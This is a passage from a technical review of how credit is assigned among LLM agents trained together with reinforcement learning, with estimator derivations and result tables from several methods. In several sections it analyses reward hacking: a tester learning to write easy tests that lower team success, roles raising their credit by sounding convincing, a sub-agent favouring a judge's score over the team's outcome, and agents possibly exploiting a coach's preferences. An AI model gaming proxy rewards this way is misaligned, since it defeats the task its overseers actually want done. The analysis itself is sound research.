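Ben-Gal and Tong estimate the missing scores with a doubly robust estimator, a standard tool for learning from logged decisions. A model predicts a score m_j for every answer. If the router picks answer j and receives reward R, the estimate is m_j + (R − m_j)/p_j, where p_j is the probability of picking that answer. Otherwise, the estimate stays at m_j. For a wrong answer with a predicted score of 0.4 and a selection probability of 0.2, the estimate is −1.6 when the router picks it and 0.4 when it doesn't, which averages to the correct value of 0. Poor predictions don't bias the result, provided that the trainer records the exact probabilities and that selection doesn't affect an answer's expected score.

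Dividing by p can give other agents' answers very large weights in agent i's credit. Once the terms are collected, the prediction error R − m of the submitted answer has a weight of 1 in that credit if agent i wrote the answer, and 1 − q/p if another agent did. In the two-agent example, agent 2's answer has p = 0.2 and q = 1, so its weight in agent 1's credit is −4. If the router picked agent 2 only 1% of the time, the weight would be −99.

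The hybrid signal keeps the predictions but drops the division from the removal part:

X_i = R − m_picked + Σ p_j · m_j − Σ q_j · m_j.

The first three terms reduce the noise from the router's random choice of answer. They subtract the predicted score of the answer it sent and add the average predicted score of all the answers it could have sent. The last sum is the team's predicted reward without agent i. The trainer calculates those predictions without using agent i's answers, so that the sum remains a valid baseline. Suppose agent 1 is right, agent 2 is wrong, and their predicted scores are 0.7 and 0.4.

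| Router picks | Probability | Doubly robust credit for agent 1 | Hybrid credit for agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| agent 2 | 0.2 | 1.84 | −0.16 |
| Average | | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The true removal contribution is 0.8. The doubly robust estimate is correct on average, while the hybrid is off by 0.4, the error in the prediction for agent 2. Agent 1's answer does not affect that error, so the hybrid's average update is still correct, but the hybrid is unsuitable for reporting how much agent 1 contributed.

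#### Measured noise

Ben-Gal and Tong measured these signals on three copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, each with its own trained adapter (a small set of added weights). One copy was prompted to do the arithmetic directly, one to write equations first, and one to give the key quantities first. The agents answered each school maths problem, taken from GSM8K, four times. For every signal, the trainer subtracted the mean of the other three runs, which gave shared reward its usual leave-one-out baseline. The table gives the mean squared update relative to shared reward. For the doubly robust estimate, the router's own network predicted the scores. For the hybrid, the prediction was the share of the other answers to the problem that gave the same final number.

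| Signal | After 25 updates | After 150 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Hybrid | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Doubly robust removal estimate | 1.90 | 15.4 |
| Exact removal contribution | 0.26 | 0.48 |

The exact contribution requires a grade for every answer, so it serves as a benchmark rather than a usable training signal. The estimate of it became far noisier as the router grew more confident, mainly for the equation-first agent, which received most of the router's picks. By update 150, that agent's estimate had 38.8 times the noise of shared reward. Even the exact contribution then had 0.98 times the noise of shared reward for that agent, compared with 0.29 and 0.17 times for the other two. The small two-agent case shows the same pattern.

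Over both checkpoints, the hybrid's noise was 0.73 times that of shared reward (95% interval 0.70 to 0.76). Correcting only for the router's luck gave 0.82, so most of the improvement came from a correction that is the same for every agent, not from individual credit. When the predictions came from the router's network instead of the agreement between answers, the hybrid was slightly noisier than shared reward, at 1.10.

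The order also reverses under GRPO's standardisation, where the hybrid had 1.92 times the noise of shared reward. With gradient clipping alone, it had 1.61 times. Ben-Gal and Tong explain that both operations fix the size of an update, so they scale a quieter signal back up. Much of the hybrid's remaining extra noise may come from problems on which all four submitted answers earn the same grade. Shared reward gives every run on such a problem an advantage of exactly zero, but the hybrid still has small differences in prediction, and dividing them by their tiny standard deviation turns them into full-sized updates. The results favouring the hybrid therefore apply more to trainers like MAGRPO's, which leaves out the division, than to ordinary GRPO.

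If the trainer can afford to grade some of the unselected answers, it can correct the estimate where the correction is worth most. Ben-Gal and Tong check a random subset of runs, correct the estimates with the same formula as Meng and colleagues, and derive the best probabilities of checking, which are proportional to

‖∇log π‖ · √( (variance of the exact result + squared error of the estimate) / cost ),

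up to a maximum of 1. The error isn't known in advance, so they spent a fifth of the budget on a random pilot to learn where it tends to be large. With enough budget to check a quarter of the runs, this left 24% of the error that uniform checking left. They tested the rule on logged answers only, not in training.

### Training with three agents

Lower noise did not produce better agents in a team of three. Ben-Gal and Tong trained agents with each signal for 500 updates, using seven random seeds and no standardisation or clipping, and tested them on 1,319 GSM8K problems. Average accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with shared reward, 3.3 with the hybrid and 3.4 with the doubly robust estimate. Before training, they had made four predictions about the order of these gains, and all four failed.

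Over the first five seeds, the hybrid was 2.9 points ahead of the doubly robust estimate (p = 0.007). Then, in one of the two remaining hybrid runs, the arithmetic agent stopped writing its final-answer line and its accuracy fell from 54% to 22%. With only seven runs, this one collapse was enough to erase the difference, so the comparison establishes little.

The doubly robust signal was many times noisier than shared reward by the end of a shorter training run, yet the 95% interval for its difference in accuracy from shared reward ran from 3.0 points worse to 0.5 points better. Noise may therefore not have been what limited the agents at this learning rate. The hybrid signal had even less room to improve learning, since shared reward was only about 1.4 times as noisy as the hybrid.

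### Training with nine agents

Individual credit should help more in larger teams because, under shared reward, more of the random variation in each agent's reward comes from other agents. If a router picks one of nine agents' answers at random, it uses a given agent's answer in about one run out of nine. In the other eight, that agent still receives the full shared reward or penalty for another agent's answer.

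The random router also makes the doubly robust estimate much less noisy. Every p is 1/9 and every q is 1/8, so the weight on another agent's prediction error is 1 − 9/8 = −1/8. The same division that magnified these errors under a confident router now nearly cancels them. For the equation-first role, with agreement between answers as the prediction, the estimate's noise relative to shared reward was 0.41 in a team of three, 0.15 in a team of six and 0.09 in a team of nine. The hybrid always gives such errors a weight of 1, and its relative noise fell only from 0.64 to 0.54.

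The same difficulty appears in recommendation systems where one stage selects candidates and a later stage ranks them. *Credit-assigned Policy Gradient for Early Stage Retrieval in Two-stage Ranking* reports that the variance of a plain policy gradient explodes at practical candidate-set sizes, because the update credits the whole set and ignores each item's contribution. Using each item's own probability of being in the set to assign credit reduces the variance, but learning the right ranking then depends on the later stage being reasonably well aligned.

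Ben-Gal and Tong fixed the design and hypotheses of the nine-agent test before training. Each team had three untrained agents, three identical copies of the equation-first agent and three of the quantity-first agent. The three copies of each agent saw the same problems, router picks and rewards, but one learned from shared reward, one from winner-take-all and one from the removal estimate. Comparing copies within a team cancels much of the luck they share. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the untrained agent, in percentage points, and, in brackets, the number of copies that lost more than five points.

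| Learning rate | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Removal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 (0 of 10) | +2.1 (0 of 10) | +4.6 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 (0 of 10) | +6.5 (0 of 10) | +4.9 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 (4 of 10) | +2.4 (1 of 10) | +8.3 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00004 | −45.2 (6 of 6) | −10.9 (3 of 6) | −7.5 (3 of 6) |
| 0.00008 | −58.4 (6 of 6) | −56.0 (6 of 6) | −49.7 (5 of 6) |

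In the main test, which covered the three lowest learning rates, the copy trained on the removal estimate beat the copy trained on shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons (p = 0.000075). Its best learning rate was also twice as high, as expected from the step-size argument. About three quarters of its average lead came from the rate of 0.00002, where training on shared reward was already breaking down. If the rate were tuned separately for each signal, the benefit would be smaller, at 5.5 points (95% interval 0.1 to 20.0).

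Winner-take-all did nearly as well as the removal estimate. The removal estimate won 21 of 30 comparisons, which is not conclusive (p = 0.071), and winner-take-all was ahead at the rate of 0.00001. Winner-take-all is a valid signal here because a random router removes its bias, and it needs no predictions. Much of the gain over shared reward may come from not rewarding agents for answers they didn't write.

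This credit problem is also very mild because the router picks at random. Nothing an agent writes affects the other agents or its own chance of selection, so all three signals train it only to answer correctly by itself. A maths grader costs almost nothing to run, so in practice one would grade all nine answers and train each agent separately. Grading only one answer makes sense when grading is expensive, for example when a person has to try the submitted answer.

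Routers that read the answers are more useful, but Ben-Gal and Tong measured only the noise with such routers and did not train nine-agent teams with one. When the router favoured answers that agreed with the others, the removal estimate still had only 0.16 to 0.20 times the noise of shared reward in a team of nine. With the confident router from the three-agent experiments, it had 0.93 times the noise of shared reward in a team of six, so it had lost nearly all of its advantage.

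All training used one 3-billion-parameter model and one dataset. The noise measurements also covered a second set of maths problems, SVAMP, where the hybrid scored 0.70. Planned measurements with a Qwen model failed a preliminary check, and Ben-Gal and Tong could not identify why.

Teams whose members build on each other's work need a different estimate, because the log doesn't contain what later roles would have written if an earlier member's contribution had been removed. For parallel solvers followed by an editor, Ben-Gal and Tong propose a critic that learns to predict the team reward from the problem and any subset of the solvers' answers. The critic is trained on random subsets, and each solver's baseline is the critic's prediction from the other solvers' answers. In a plain chain, only one role writes at a time, so this baseline reduces to an ordinary prediction from the context, like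 the one MARFT's critic already provides.

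## Can role rewards or model judges replace counterfactuals?

A trainer can avoid reruns by scoring each role's message directly, either with a program, such as one that runs the executor's code, or with a language model that rates the message. These local scores can also separate better messages from worse ones when every run in a group fails. Under shared reward, the roles learn nothing from such a group, and if a team solves a hard problem 10% of the time, all runs in a group of eight fail 43% of the time. However, a local score may not be factored, meaning that a role can raise it without raising the team reward.

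### Scoring roles with rules

*STRONGER-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AT-GRPO, which combines local scores with a different way of sampling. In its coding team, a coder writes a program and a tester writes a test case. Both then revise their work for up to four turns, using a record of where the program and test disagreed. As with MAGRPO, separate runs of this team would give poor comparisons from the second turn on.

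AT-GRPO keeps a single conversation. At every turn, each role writes four candidate messages in the same context. The trainer scores them, calculates their group-relative advantages, and adds only the highest-scoring candidate to the conversation. With two roles and four turns, this takes 32 messages per problem. C3 would take 480 to test four messages at each of those eight decision points and continue each one four times.

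The reward for role i is

r_i = α · r_team + r_local,i,

with α = 1 in the experiments. In the coding team, r_team is the share of a fixed set of tests that the program passes. The coder's local reward is mostly the same share, with small additions for code that compiles and runs. The tester's local reward depends mainly on whether a program known to be correct passes its tests.

The table gives percentage accuracy for teams built on Qwen3-8B. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and Plan-Path asks for a route across a grid.

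| Task | Untrained team | GRPO | AT-GRPO, shared weights | AT-GRPO, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 72.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| Sokoban | 16.0 | 30.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Plan-Path | 71.0 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.0 | 24.2 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| APPS | 44.4 | 40.2 | 45.8 | 46.5 |
| CodeContests | 17.6 | 10.3 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| AIME24 | 36.6 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| AIME25 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 35.2 | 40.0 |
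| OlympiadBench | 56.5 | 53.2 | 56.8 | 56.6 |

Ordinary GRPO made this team worse on all six coding and maths benchmarks, while AT-GRPO improved it on all nine tasks. AT-GRPO's largest gain over GRPO was on Sokoban, but it depended on model size. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, AT-GRPO reached only 10% to 11.5% on that task. If both methods used the same role rewards, as the description of the experiments suggests, the difference in their results comes from the sampling, not the local scores.

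Zhao and colleagues tested the local scores more directly in an ablation that reduced r_team to 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise, and kept only a format check as the local reward. The accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter team fell from 96% to 93% on Sokoban and from 93% to 89% on Plan-Path, and stayed at 99.5% on Sudoku. The detailed local scores therefore added at most four percentage points on these tasks.

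The ablation didn't cover coding or maths. In the puzzles, both roles propose a solution, such as a filled grid or a list of moves, so a program can check each proposal separately. But in coding, the value of a test case depends on what the coder does after reading it.

### A tester that learns to write easy tests

The team reward, r_team, gives AT-GRPO's tester no training signal. The tester's four candidate tests accompany the same program, and only one of them enters the conversation, so all four receive the same r_team. Subtracting the group mean cancels r_team, leaving only the local reward to distinguish the tests.

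Suppose half of the coder's first programs have a bug, and the coder fixes any bug that a test reveals. An easy test, such as sorting an empty list, always has the right expected output but reveals only 10% of bugs. A demanding test has the right expected output 70% of the time and reveals 50% of bugs.

| Test | Tester's local reward | Team's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| easy | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| demanding | 0.7 | 0.75 |

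The tester learns to write easy tests, even though they lower the team's success rate by 20 percentage points. Rerunning the coder to measure each test's own team reward wouldn't be enough to fix this. With α = 1, the easy test would still score higher, 1.55 to 1.45, and α would have to exceed 1.5 to reverse the order.

Zhao and colleagues' appendix also defines a mutation score, which would reward demanding tests because it measures how many deliberately broken programs the tests catch. But it is unclear how much this score counted, because the weights for the tester's three reward components are supposed to add up to 1 and are given as 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8.

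To justify continuing only the top-scoring candidate, Zhao and colleagues assume that a higher-scoring candidate never has a lower chance of eventual success under optimal play. This is close to assuming that the score is factored, and the tester's score violates it. Their proof also treats candidates with equal scores as equally good, which the stated assumption doesn't guarantee. For example, two correct tests get the same score even if only one reveals the bug.

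Continuing each training run with only the best of four candidates also changes what later roles read. If half of all plans are good and the score always identifies them, the executor sees a good plan in 94% of training runs. After training, the planner writes only one plan, so the executor may see bad plans much more often than it did during training.

Local rules can also reward roles for conflicting moves. On Plan-Path, the planner earns most of its local reward for a move on a shortest route, while the tool-using role earns most of its own for not ending up further from the goal. If a wall makes the shortest route lead away from the goal at first, the tool-using role loses most of its local reward when it makes the same correct move that the planner is rewarded for.

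### Keeping the local reward small

The main reply to these objections is that a trainer can give the local reward a small weight. Let T be the average team reward after a message, L its average local reward, between 0 and 1, and β the weight on L. If training on T + βL favours this message over the best one for the team, whose values are T* and L*, then

T + βL ≥ T* + βL*, and therefore T ≥ T* − β.

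With β = 0.1, the local reward can lower the team reward by at most 0.1. In the testing example, any β below 2/3 makes the demanding test the better choice. AT-GRPO weights the two rewards equally, which corresponds to β = 1 and gives no useful bound when the team reward lies between 0 and 1. The argument also holds only if the trainer knows, or can at least sample, each message's own T.

Li and colleagues, who developed CCPO, use a small local adjustment in a second method, SEPO. After each run, the thinker and the solver rate their own and each other's contributions on a fixed scale. Role i's combined rating is

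s_i = η · (its own rating) + (1 − η) · (its partner's rating of it),

where η sets how much the self-rating counts. Its share of the credit is w_i = s_i / (s_1 + s_2). The trainer can then subtract the role's average share over the runs on the same problem, which gives a bonus b_i. With R = +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the role's reward is

r_i = R + 0.2 · b_i if the answer is right, and R − 0.2 · b_i if it is wrong.

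A role with a larger share therefore gains more from a success and loses more from a failure. The bonus lies between −1 and 1, so the reward is always at least 0.8 for a right answer and at most −0.8 for a wrong one.

This still isn't factored, because a role can raise its share by sounding convincing without changing the answer. But the possible harm is limited, since raising b_i by 0.5 adds at most 0.1 to the reward, the same amount that a five-percentage-point rise in the team's success rate would add.

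Standardising the rewards can remove that limit by magnifying small differences, as it did with Ben-Gal and Tong's hybrid signal. Suppose all four runs on a problem are right, and the thinker's share is 0.5 in the first three and 0.7 in the fourth. The thinker's reward is then 0.99 in each of the first three runs and 1.03 in the fourth. After the trainer subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are −0.58 for each of the first three and +1.73 for the fourth, the same as if only the fourth run had been right.

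Li and colleagues compared SEPO with shared reward using GSPO, which normally standardises rewards in this way. The table shows percentage accuracy with shared reward before each arrow and with SEPO after it.

| Team | MATH500 | AIME25 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.8 → 59.2 | 6.7 → 6.7 | 42.5 → 35.0 | 46.2 → 46.5 | 16.2 → 16.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 87.0 → 87.0 | 30.0 → 30.0 | 82.5 → 85.0 | 73.3 → 73.3 | 27.9 → 26.5 |
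| Olmo 3 7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | 87.2 → 87.4 | 33.3 → 33.3 | 72.5 → 82.5 | 69.1 → 69.1 | 27.9 → 25.4 |

SEPO did better in six comparisons, worse in three and the same in six, with an average gain of only 0.2 points. Its largest gain was 10 points on AMC23, which amounts to four problems. SEPO beat CCPO in six comparisons, lost in six and tied in three, so CCPO's extra solo runs brought no clear benefit here. Each result comes from a single training run, and Li and colleagues claim no theoretical guarantee for SEPO.

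### Rating every action with a judge

A judge can also score work that no program can check. In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, Li, Ren and Yan (2026) train teams with MAPPA, in which a stronger model coaches the team by scoring every action from 0 to 10. The coach reads the role's instructions, the context the role saw, its action and any tool output. If an analyst's code stops because a file is missing, for example, the coach can lower the score of the role that should have saved the file. In these experiments, the coach received the correct answer or the measured results only when it scored the last role's final action.

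The trainer adds the scores of later actions to each action's own score, so a role also benefits when the coach gives the work that follows high scores. Because the scores are never negative, this sum can favour longer runs. For example, three actions that each score 5 can add up to more than a single action that scores 10.

Li, Ren and Yan tested MAPPA on two kinds of team. In the maths team, one agent drafts a solution, another checks it with code and a third gives the final answer. In the data-science team, the agents prepare data, fit a model and write predictions for tasks from the DSBench benchmark. The table gives percentages before training and at the best checkpoint.

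| Test | Model | Untrained | MAPPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC, 32 problems | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 60.9 | 78.1 |
| AMC, 32 problems | Qwen3-4B | 78.1 | 85.9 |
| AIME 2025, 30 problems | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 24.2 | 29.2 |
| AIME 2025, 30 problems | Qwen3-4B | 49.2 | 66.7 |
| DSBench, 6 tasks | Qwen3-4B | 50.0 | 66.7 |

Each gain comes from a single training run and looks larger because the test problems were used to choose the best checkpoint. The baselines are untrained teams, so the results show that a team can learn from a judge's scores, but not that those scores work better than shared reward.

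The DSBench results also illustrate the danger of scores that aren't factored. The team succeeded in 12 of 24 attempts before training, 16 after 11 passes through the training tasks and 14 after 21 passes. Meanwhile, the average score of the role that prepares the data fell from 5.43 to 5.09, then rose to 5.60. This isn't a proper test of factoredness, because the other roles were changing too, but Li, Ren and Yan warn that a coach's scores may improve while the team's success stalls or declines.

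In the second half of training, the team's success rate fell only on classification tasks, where it predicts a category. The coach had given higher average scores on regression tasks, where the team predicts a number, and Li, Ren and Yan suggest that the agents learned to exploit this preference. But the agents can't choose their task, and by the baseline rule, a bonus that depends only on the task adds noise without changing the average update. The preference could mislead the agents only if it also affected how the coach ranked different actions on the same task. The decline was two attempts out of 16, so it may also be due to chance.

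### Credit written in words

In *LangMARL*, a critic assesses each agent in words, and these assessments guide changes to the agent's written policy, a set of instructions and examples in its prompt. The model weights stay fixed. A language model merges the suggested changes from a batch of runs before it rewrites the policy.

After five rounds, this method scored higher than seven other prompting methods on every task. With GPT-3.5-turbo, it reached 60.2% on HotPotQA, 56.0% on MATH and 73.2% on the HumanEval coding benchmark, compared with 59.1%, 53.8% and 70.1% for the best alternatives. Its lead was larger in a game where 20 agents using GPT-4o-mini move pistons to push a ball. It earned an average reward of 22.9, compared with 14.3 for the next-best method.

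When an ablation replaced the individual assessments with shared feedback on the team's result, the agents improved more slowly and ended with lower scores. This is more direct evidence than MAPPA provides that individual credit from a judge helps, although the experiment revised prompts rather than training weights with reinforcement learning.

Factoredness doesn't apply directly to written feedback, because there is no individual reward to compare with the team's. The equivalent requirement is that if the feedback implies that revising one agent's policy will raise the team reward, the revision should raise it when the other agents' policies are held fixed. A trainer could check this by running the team before and after the revision. LangMARL's published algorithm adopts revisions without this check.

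### Do judges agree with reruns?

No one appears to have published a measurement of how well a judge's credit for each role agrees with reruns. Chen and colleagues checked C3 and a trained critic against fresh continuations, which would also be a suitable reference for a language-model judge, but they did not test one.

The closest evidence comes from work on debugging. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) cites results from Who&When, a benchmark for finding the cause of failures in agent runs, where judges identified the correct step only about 14% of the time. Finding the decisive step in a long run is a different task from rating alternatives, so a judge that fails at it might still recognise the better of two plans. But the result is a reason to test a judge's account of who caused a failure before trusting it.

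*DoVer* (2025) tests such accounts by having a model propose which step or agent caused the failure, editing the run at that point, and letting the agents continue from there. If the team then succeeds, the edit helped, but the original step may not have been the cause, since a good enough correction might rescue a run that went wrong elsewhere. *Causal Agent Replay* instead resamples the suspected step from the same policy and compares the distributions of outcomes, which is closer to C3's comparison.

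A trainer can keep a judge's errors from biasing training by also rerunning a random sample of messages. The judge's rating could serve as the provisional credit in Meng and colleagues' correction formula, and a more accurate judge would reduce the noise.

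## How are large agent teams trained in practice?

Moonshot AI, Ant Group and General Reasoning have each published a method for training large agent teams, and none of these methods reruns the team to measure an agent's contribution. In Kimi K2.5, Moonshot trained only the agent that delegates work. Ant Group's M-GRPO trains a leader and a sub-agent on different rewards. General Reasoning trained every agent in Avalon-M1 on the same advantage.

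Other companies disclose less. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator, an agent that creates other agents and assigns their tasks. Public documents about OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code describe agents working in parallel but do not specify whether the companies train them to coordinate. Of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, only C3 explicitly estimates counterfactual credit for individual messages.

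### Training only the orchestrator

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, describes Agent Swarm, in which an orchestrator splits a task into parts, creates a sub-agent for each part and combines the results. Reinforcement learning changes only the orchestrator's weights. The sub-agents run on fixed copies of the model from an earlier stage of training, and their reports count as observations during training, just as search results do.

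The developers say they freeze the sub-agents to avoid ambiguous credit and unstable training. Freezing removes the need to work out what each sub-agent should learn from the result. It also keeps the sub-agents' behaviour from shifting with every update while the orchestrator learns, although the trainer switches from small sub-agents to larger ones partway through to save computation.

Freezing doesn't make the orchestrator's signal less noisy. In the original planner–executor team, five sixths of the variance in the planner's signal comes from the executor, whether or not the executor is learning. Freezing also limits the team's performance. If a frozen executor succeeds 80% of the time when given a good plan, even a perfect planner can't raise the team's success rate above 80%.

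The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf.

The main term, r_perf, scores the team's result. The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, to prevent "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator does all the work itself, much as ReMA's planning role sometimes did. Because the orchestrator could earn this reward by creating sub-agents that do nothing useful, r_finish also rewards it for the share of assigned subtasks that get finished.

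Suppose both weights are 0.1 and r_parallel is 1 whenever the orchestrator delegates. The orchestrator succeeds 60% of the time when working alone but at first only 50% of the time when delegating, and the sub-agents finish 80% of their subtasks. The average reward is then 0.60 for working alone and 0.50 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.68 for delegating, so the orchestrator keeps delegating and has a chance to get better at it. The developers reduce both weights to zero over the course of training, after which delegating earns a higher average reward only if it succeeds more often than working alone. Until then, r_finish could favour trivial subtasks, just as a tester's local reward can favour easy tests.

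Moonshot also limits how long a run can take, measured in critical steps. At each stage, the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or launches a group of sub-agents, and the stage lasts as long as its slowest sub-agent:

critical steps = Σ ( orchestrator's steps + most steps by any one sub-agent ), summed over the stages.

If the orchestrator takes one step to launch three sub-agents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps, and one more step to write the answer, the run has 1 + 30 + 1 = 32 critical steps. The agents take 54 steps in all. Splitting the 30-step job into two 15-step jobs reduces the number of critical steps to 17. Adding another 12-step sub-agent to the original three leaves it at 32.

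Kimi K2.5 scored 78.4% with Agent Swarm and 60.6% alone on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research. But a single agent that discarded its history when its context filled up scored 74.9%, so much of the swarm's advantage may come from keeping each agent's context short. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts, the swarm scored 79.0% and the single agent 72.7%. *Kimi K2.5* reports no comparison with a swarm whose sub-agents also learn, so these results don't show that freezing the sub-agents was necessary.

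### Training a leader and a sub-agent

Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group made that comparison on a smaller scale in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*. They trained a leader that plans and writes the final answer, and a sub-agent that searches the web and reports back. The two are copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B with separate weights. The leader can call the sub-agent any number of times, so the number of sub-agent traces varies from run to run, which makes training in batches harder than it would be with a fixed number.

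M-GRPO runs the team eight times on each question and takes a fixed number of sub-agent traces, eight, from each run. If the leader made fewer than eight sub-agent calls, the trainer copies randomly chosen traces from that run to reach eight, and if it made more, the trainer drops the excess at random. The limit of eight is meant to cover about 99% of runs, so dropping should be rare. Each question provides 8 leader traces and 64 sub-agent traces, and the trainer calculates group-relative advantages separately for each role. The published rule doesn't cover runs in which the leader makes no calls, where there are no traces to copy.

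This also gives every run the same total weight in the sub-agent's update. A trace from a run with two calls appears four times on average, and a trace from a run with eight calls appears once, so long searches can't dominate the batch. But a useful report may end the search, so the number of calls depends partly on what the sub-agent reports. As a result, a report from a short successful run counts more in the update than one from a long successful run. The 1/T weight in ReMA has a similar effect, and it may have encouraged short, lazy runs.

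The leader's reward is 0.1 for a valid format plus 0.9 for a correct answer. The sub-agent's reward for each call is

0.1 · format + 0.4 · leader's correctness + 0.5 · judge's rating.

Either role gets a reward of 0 if its format is invalid. All of the sub-agent's reports in one run share the same correctness score, so if they are all valid, their rewards differ only by the judge's rating of how well the sub-agent did each subtask. Suppose the ratings run from 0 to 1. A report rated 0.9 earns 0.95 if the leader answers correctly and 0.55 if not. A report rated 0.2 earns 0.60 if the leader answers correctly, so a poor report in a successful run can earn more than a good one in a failed run.

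Hong and colleagues argue that the balance between these terms is crucial. Too much weight on the team's result makes the sub-agent's signal noisy, because the leader may fail for other reasons, while too much weight on the judge may teach the sub-agent to score well without helping the team. But they report no test of other weights, and their judge's score already counts for more than the correct answer. The sub-agent could therefore gain more by raising that score than it would lose by making the team fail.

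Training both the leader and the sub-agent gave better results than training only the leader on all three benchmarks (GAIA, XBench-DeepSearch and WebWalkerQA). The jointly trained team stayed ahead throughout the second stage of training, which used difficult questions. Both teams started that stage from the same checkpoint, after learning the required answer formats on easier questions. The team with the frozen sub-agent earned higher training rewards than a single agent trained with GRPO.

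This is evidence that freezing sub-agents can reduce performance, but it doesn't show that Moonshot was wrong to freeze them. Hong and colleagues trained one kind of sub-agent, whereas Kimi K2.5's orchestrator can create up to 100 sub-agents, according to Zhang's survey of orchestration. The jointly trained sub-agent also learned from the judge's ratings, so the gain may come from that extra signal rather than from sharing the leader's reward.

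The evidence for copying and dropping traces is weaker. M-GRPO did better with this alignment than an earlier implementation without it, but the earlier implementation also trained on text from older versions of the models, which could explain some or all of the difference.

### One advantage for every agent

*Avalon-M1* tests whether shared reward alone can train a larger team. Its model, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at a time. One copy of the model acts as a chief executive that reads the task, hires up to eight specialists and gives each a role. It can also fire specialists or hire new ones during a run. All the agents use the same weights, share files and a message board, and can read each other's full traces.

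For each run i, the trainer adds up the rewards that all the agents collect:

R_i = Σ_k Σ_t r_(i,k,t),

where k runs over the agents and t over the tokens in each agent's trace. It usually compares 16 runs of the same task, calculates a group-relative advantage for each run, and applies that number to every token written by any agent. For some long tasks, such as growing an investment, a different formula penalises the risk of ruin more heavily, but the agents still share the result.

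Specialists usually write far more text between them than the chief executive, so they account for most of the update. Scaling down their part is risky when all the roles share model weights. The log-probability of a run is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so weighting every token equally gives the correct average update, leaving aside normalisation and clipping. Halving the weight on specialists' tokens would shift the model's learning from doing the work towards managing, and the update would no longer follow the gradient of the team's reward. If each role had separate model weights, halving one role's advantages would only halve the size of its updates.

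The trainer also penalises mistakes that a program can recognise. The penalty is 0.1 per token of a turn that contains a malformed tool call, and 0.05 per token of a step in which a call causes an error. These penalties discourage technical mistakes but don't measure whether an agent helped the team.

#### Encouraging agents to work together

Like Moonshot, General Reasoning gives its model an explicit incentive to use other agents. Each run limits how many specialists the model can hire, and the trainer deducts a fixed amount w from the reward for every unfilled place. With a limit of eight and w = 0.02, a model that hires five specialists loses 0.06 for the three unfilled places. It should then hire a sixth unless that lowers the expected reward before deductions by more than 0.02, so the growth of teams under this rule doesn't show that larger teams do better. The limit is zero in 20%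 of runs so that the model also practises working alone, but about 90% of its training tokens come from teams.

A time limit gives the agents another reason to divide the work. Only rewards collected before the limit count. The limit starts at 2 hours and rises to just over 5 hours by the end of training. The trainer calculates time from standard speeds for reading and writing text, so that a busy server doesn't affect the result. The developers prefer tasks that give credit for partial progress, such as software graded by the share of tests it passes, because a run that stops early still gets a useful score.

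Suppose a single agent writes code that passes 20 more tests every hour. A team of five spends half an hour planning, and then each member adds 16 an hour. After half an hour the single agent has passed 10 tests and the team none, but after two hours the team leads by 120 to 40. A longer time limit therefore lets the team make up for the time it spent planning. However, two runs that collect the same reward before the limit get the same score, even if one finishes much earlier.

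*Avalon-M1* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trained with a collaboration bonus and a latency penalty added to the team's outcome reward, but gives no formulas or weights. A latency penalty would generally favour the faster of two equally successful runs, while a time limit doesn't distinguish between runs that both finish within it. A collaboration bonus could encourage needless delegation, depending on what earns it.

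These incentives suggest that developers don't expect rewarding the final result to be enough to make agents collaborate. Individual credit wouldn't necessarily solve this, because even an exact advantage would train the model to stop delegating as long as working alone gave better results.

#### Averaging out the noise

General Reasoning deals with noisy credit by using large batches. Each update uses 200 groups of runs at first and up to 900 later. If nine agents contribute equally and independently to the variance of the team reward, eight ninths of the variance in each agent's signal comes from the others. A trainer would then need about nine times as many runs to estimate the update as accurately as it could without that noise.

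The developers identify two more sources of noise. Runs can contain millions of tokens, many of which have little effect on the outcome but receive the same advantage as the rest. The model also trains on 147 environments, including software, finance, research and games, so each kind of task makes up only a small part of each batch. To use training time well, the trainer samples environments more often when the model's scores on them are changing, and favours tasks with large differences between runs.

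The batches contained up to 900 groups, still fewer than the number beyond which the developers expect little further benefit. They also say it is unclear whether the method can scale to teams of hundreds of agents. Some developers already run far larger teams but have not published how they train them. *Avalon-M1* cites OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, in which the group that produced the final proof had around 10,000 agents running at once.

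#### What shared reward achieved

Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. Scores improved on 12 of the benchmarks (p = 0.009). They rose from 34.7% to 54.8% on a deep-research test, from 24.1% to 41.5% on a finance test, and from 8.1% to 18.9% on a set of long engineering and research tasks. These three benchmarks account for more than half of the total gain. Each score is an average over runs with limits of zero, two, four and eight specialists, so the gain includes any improvement in working without specialists.

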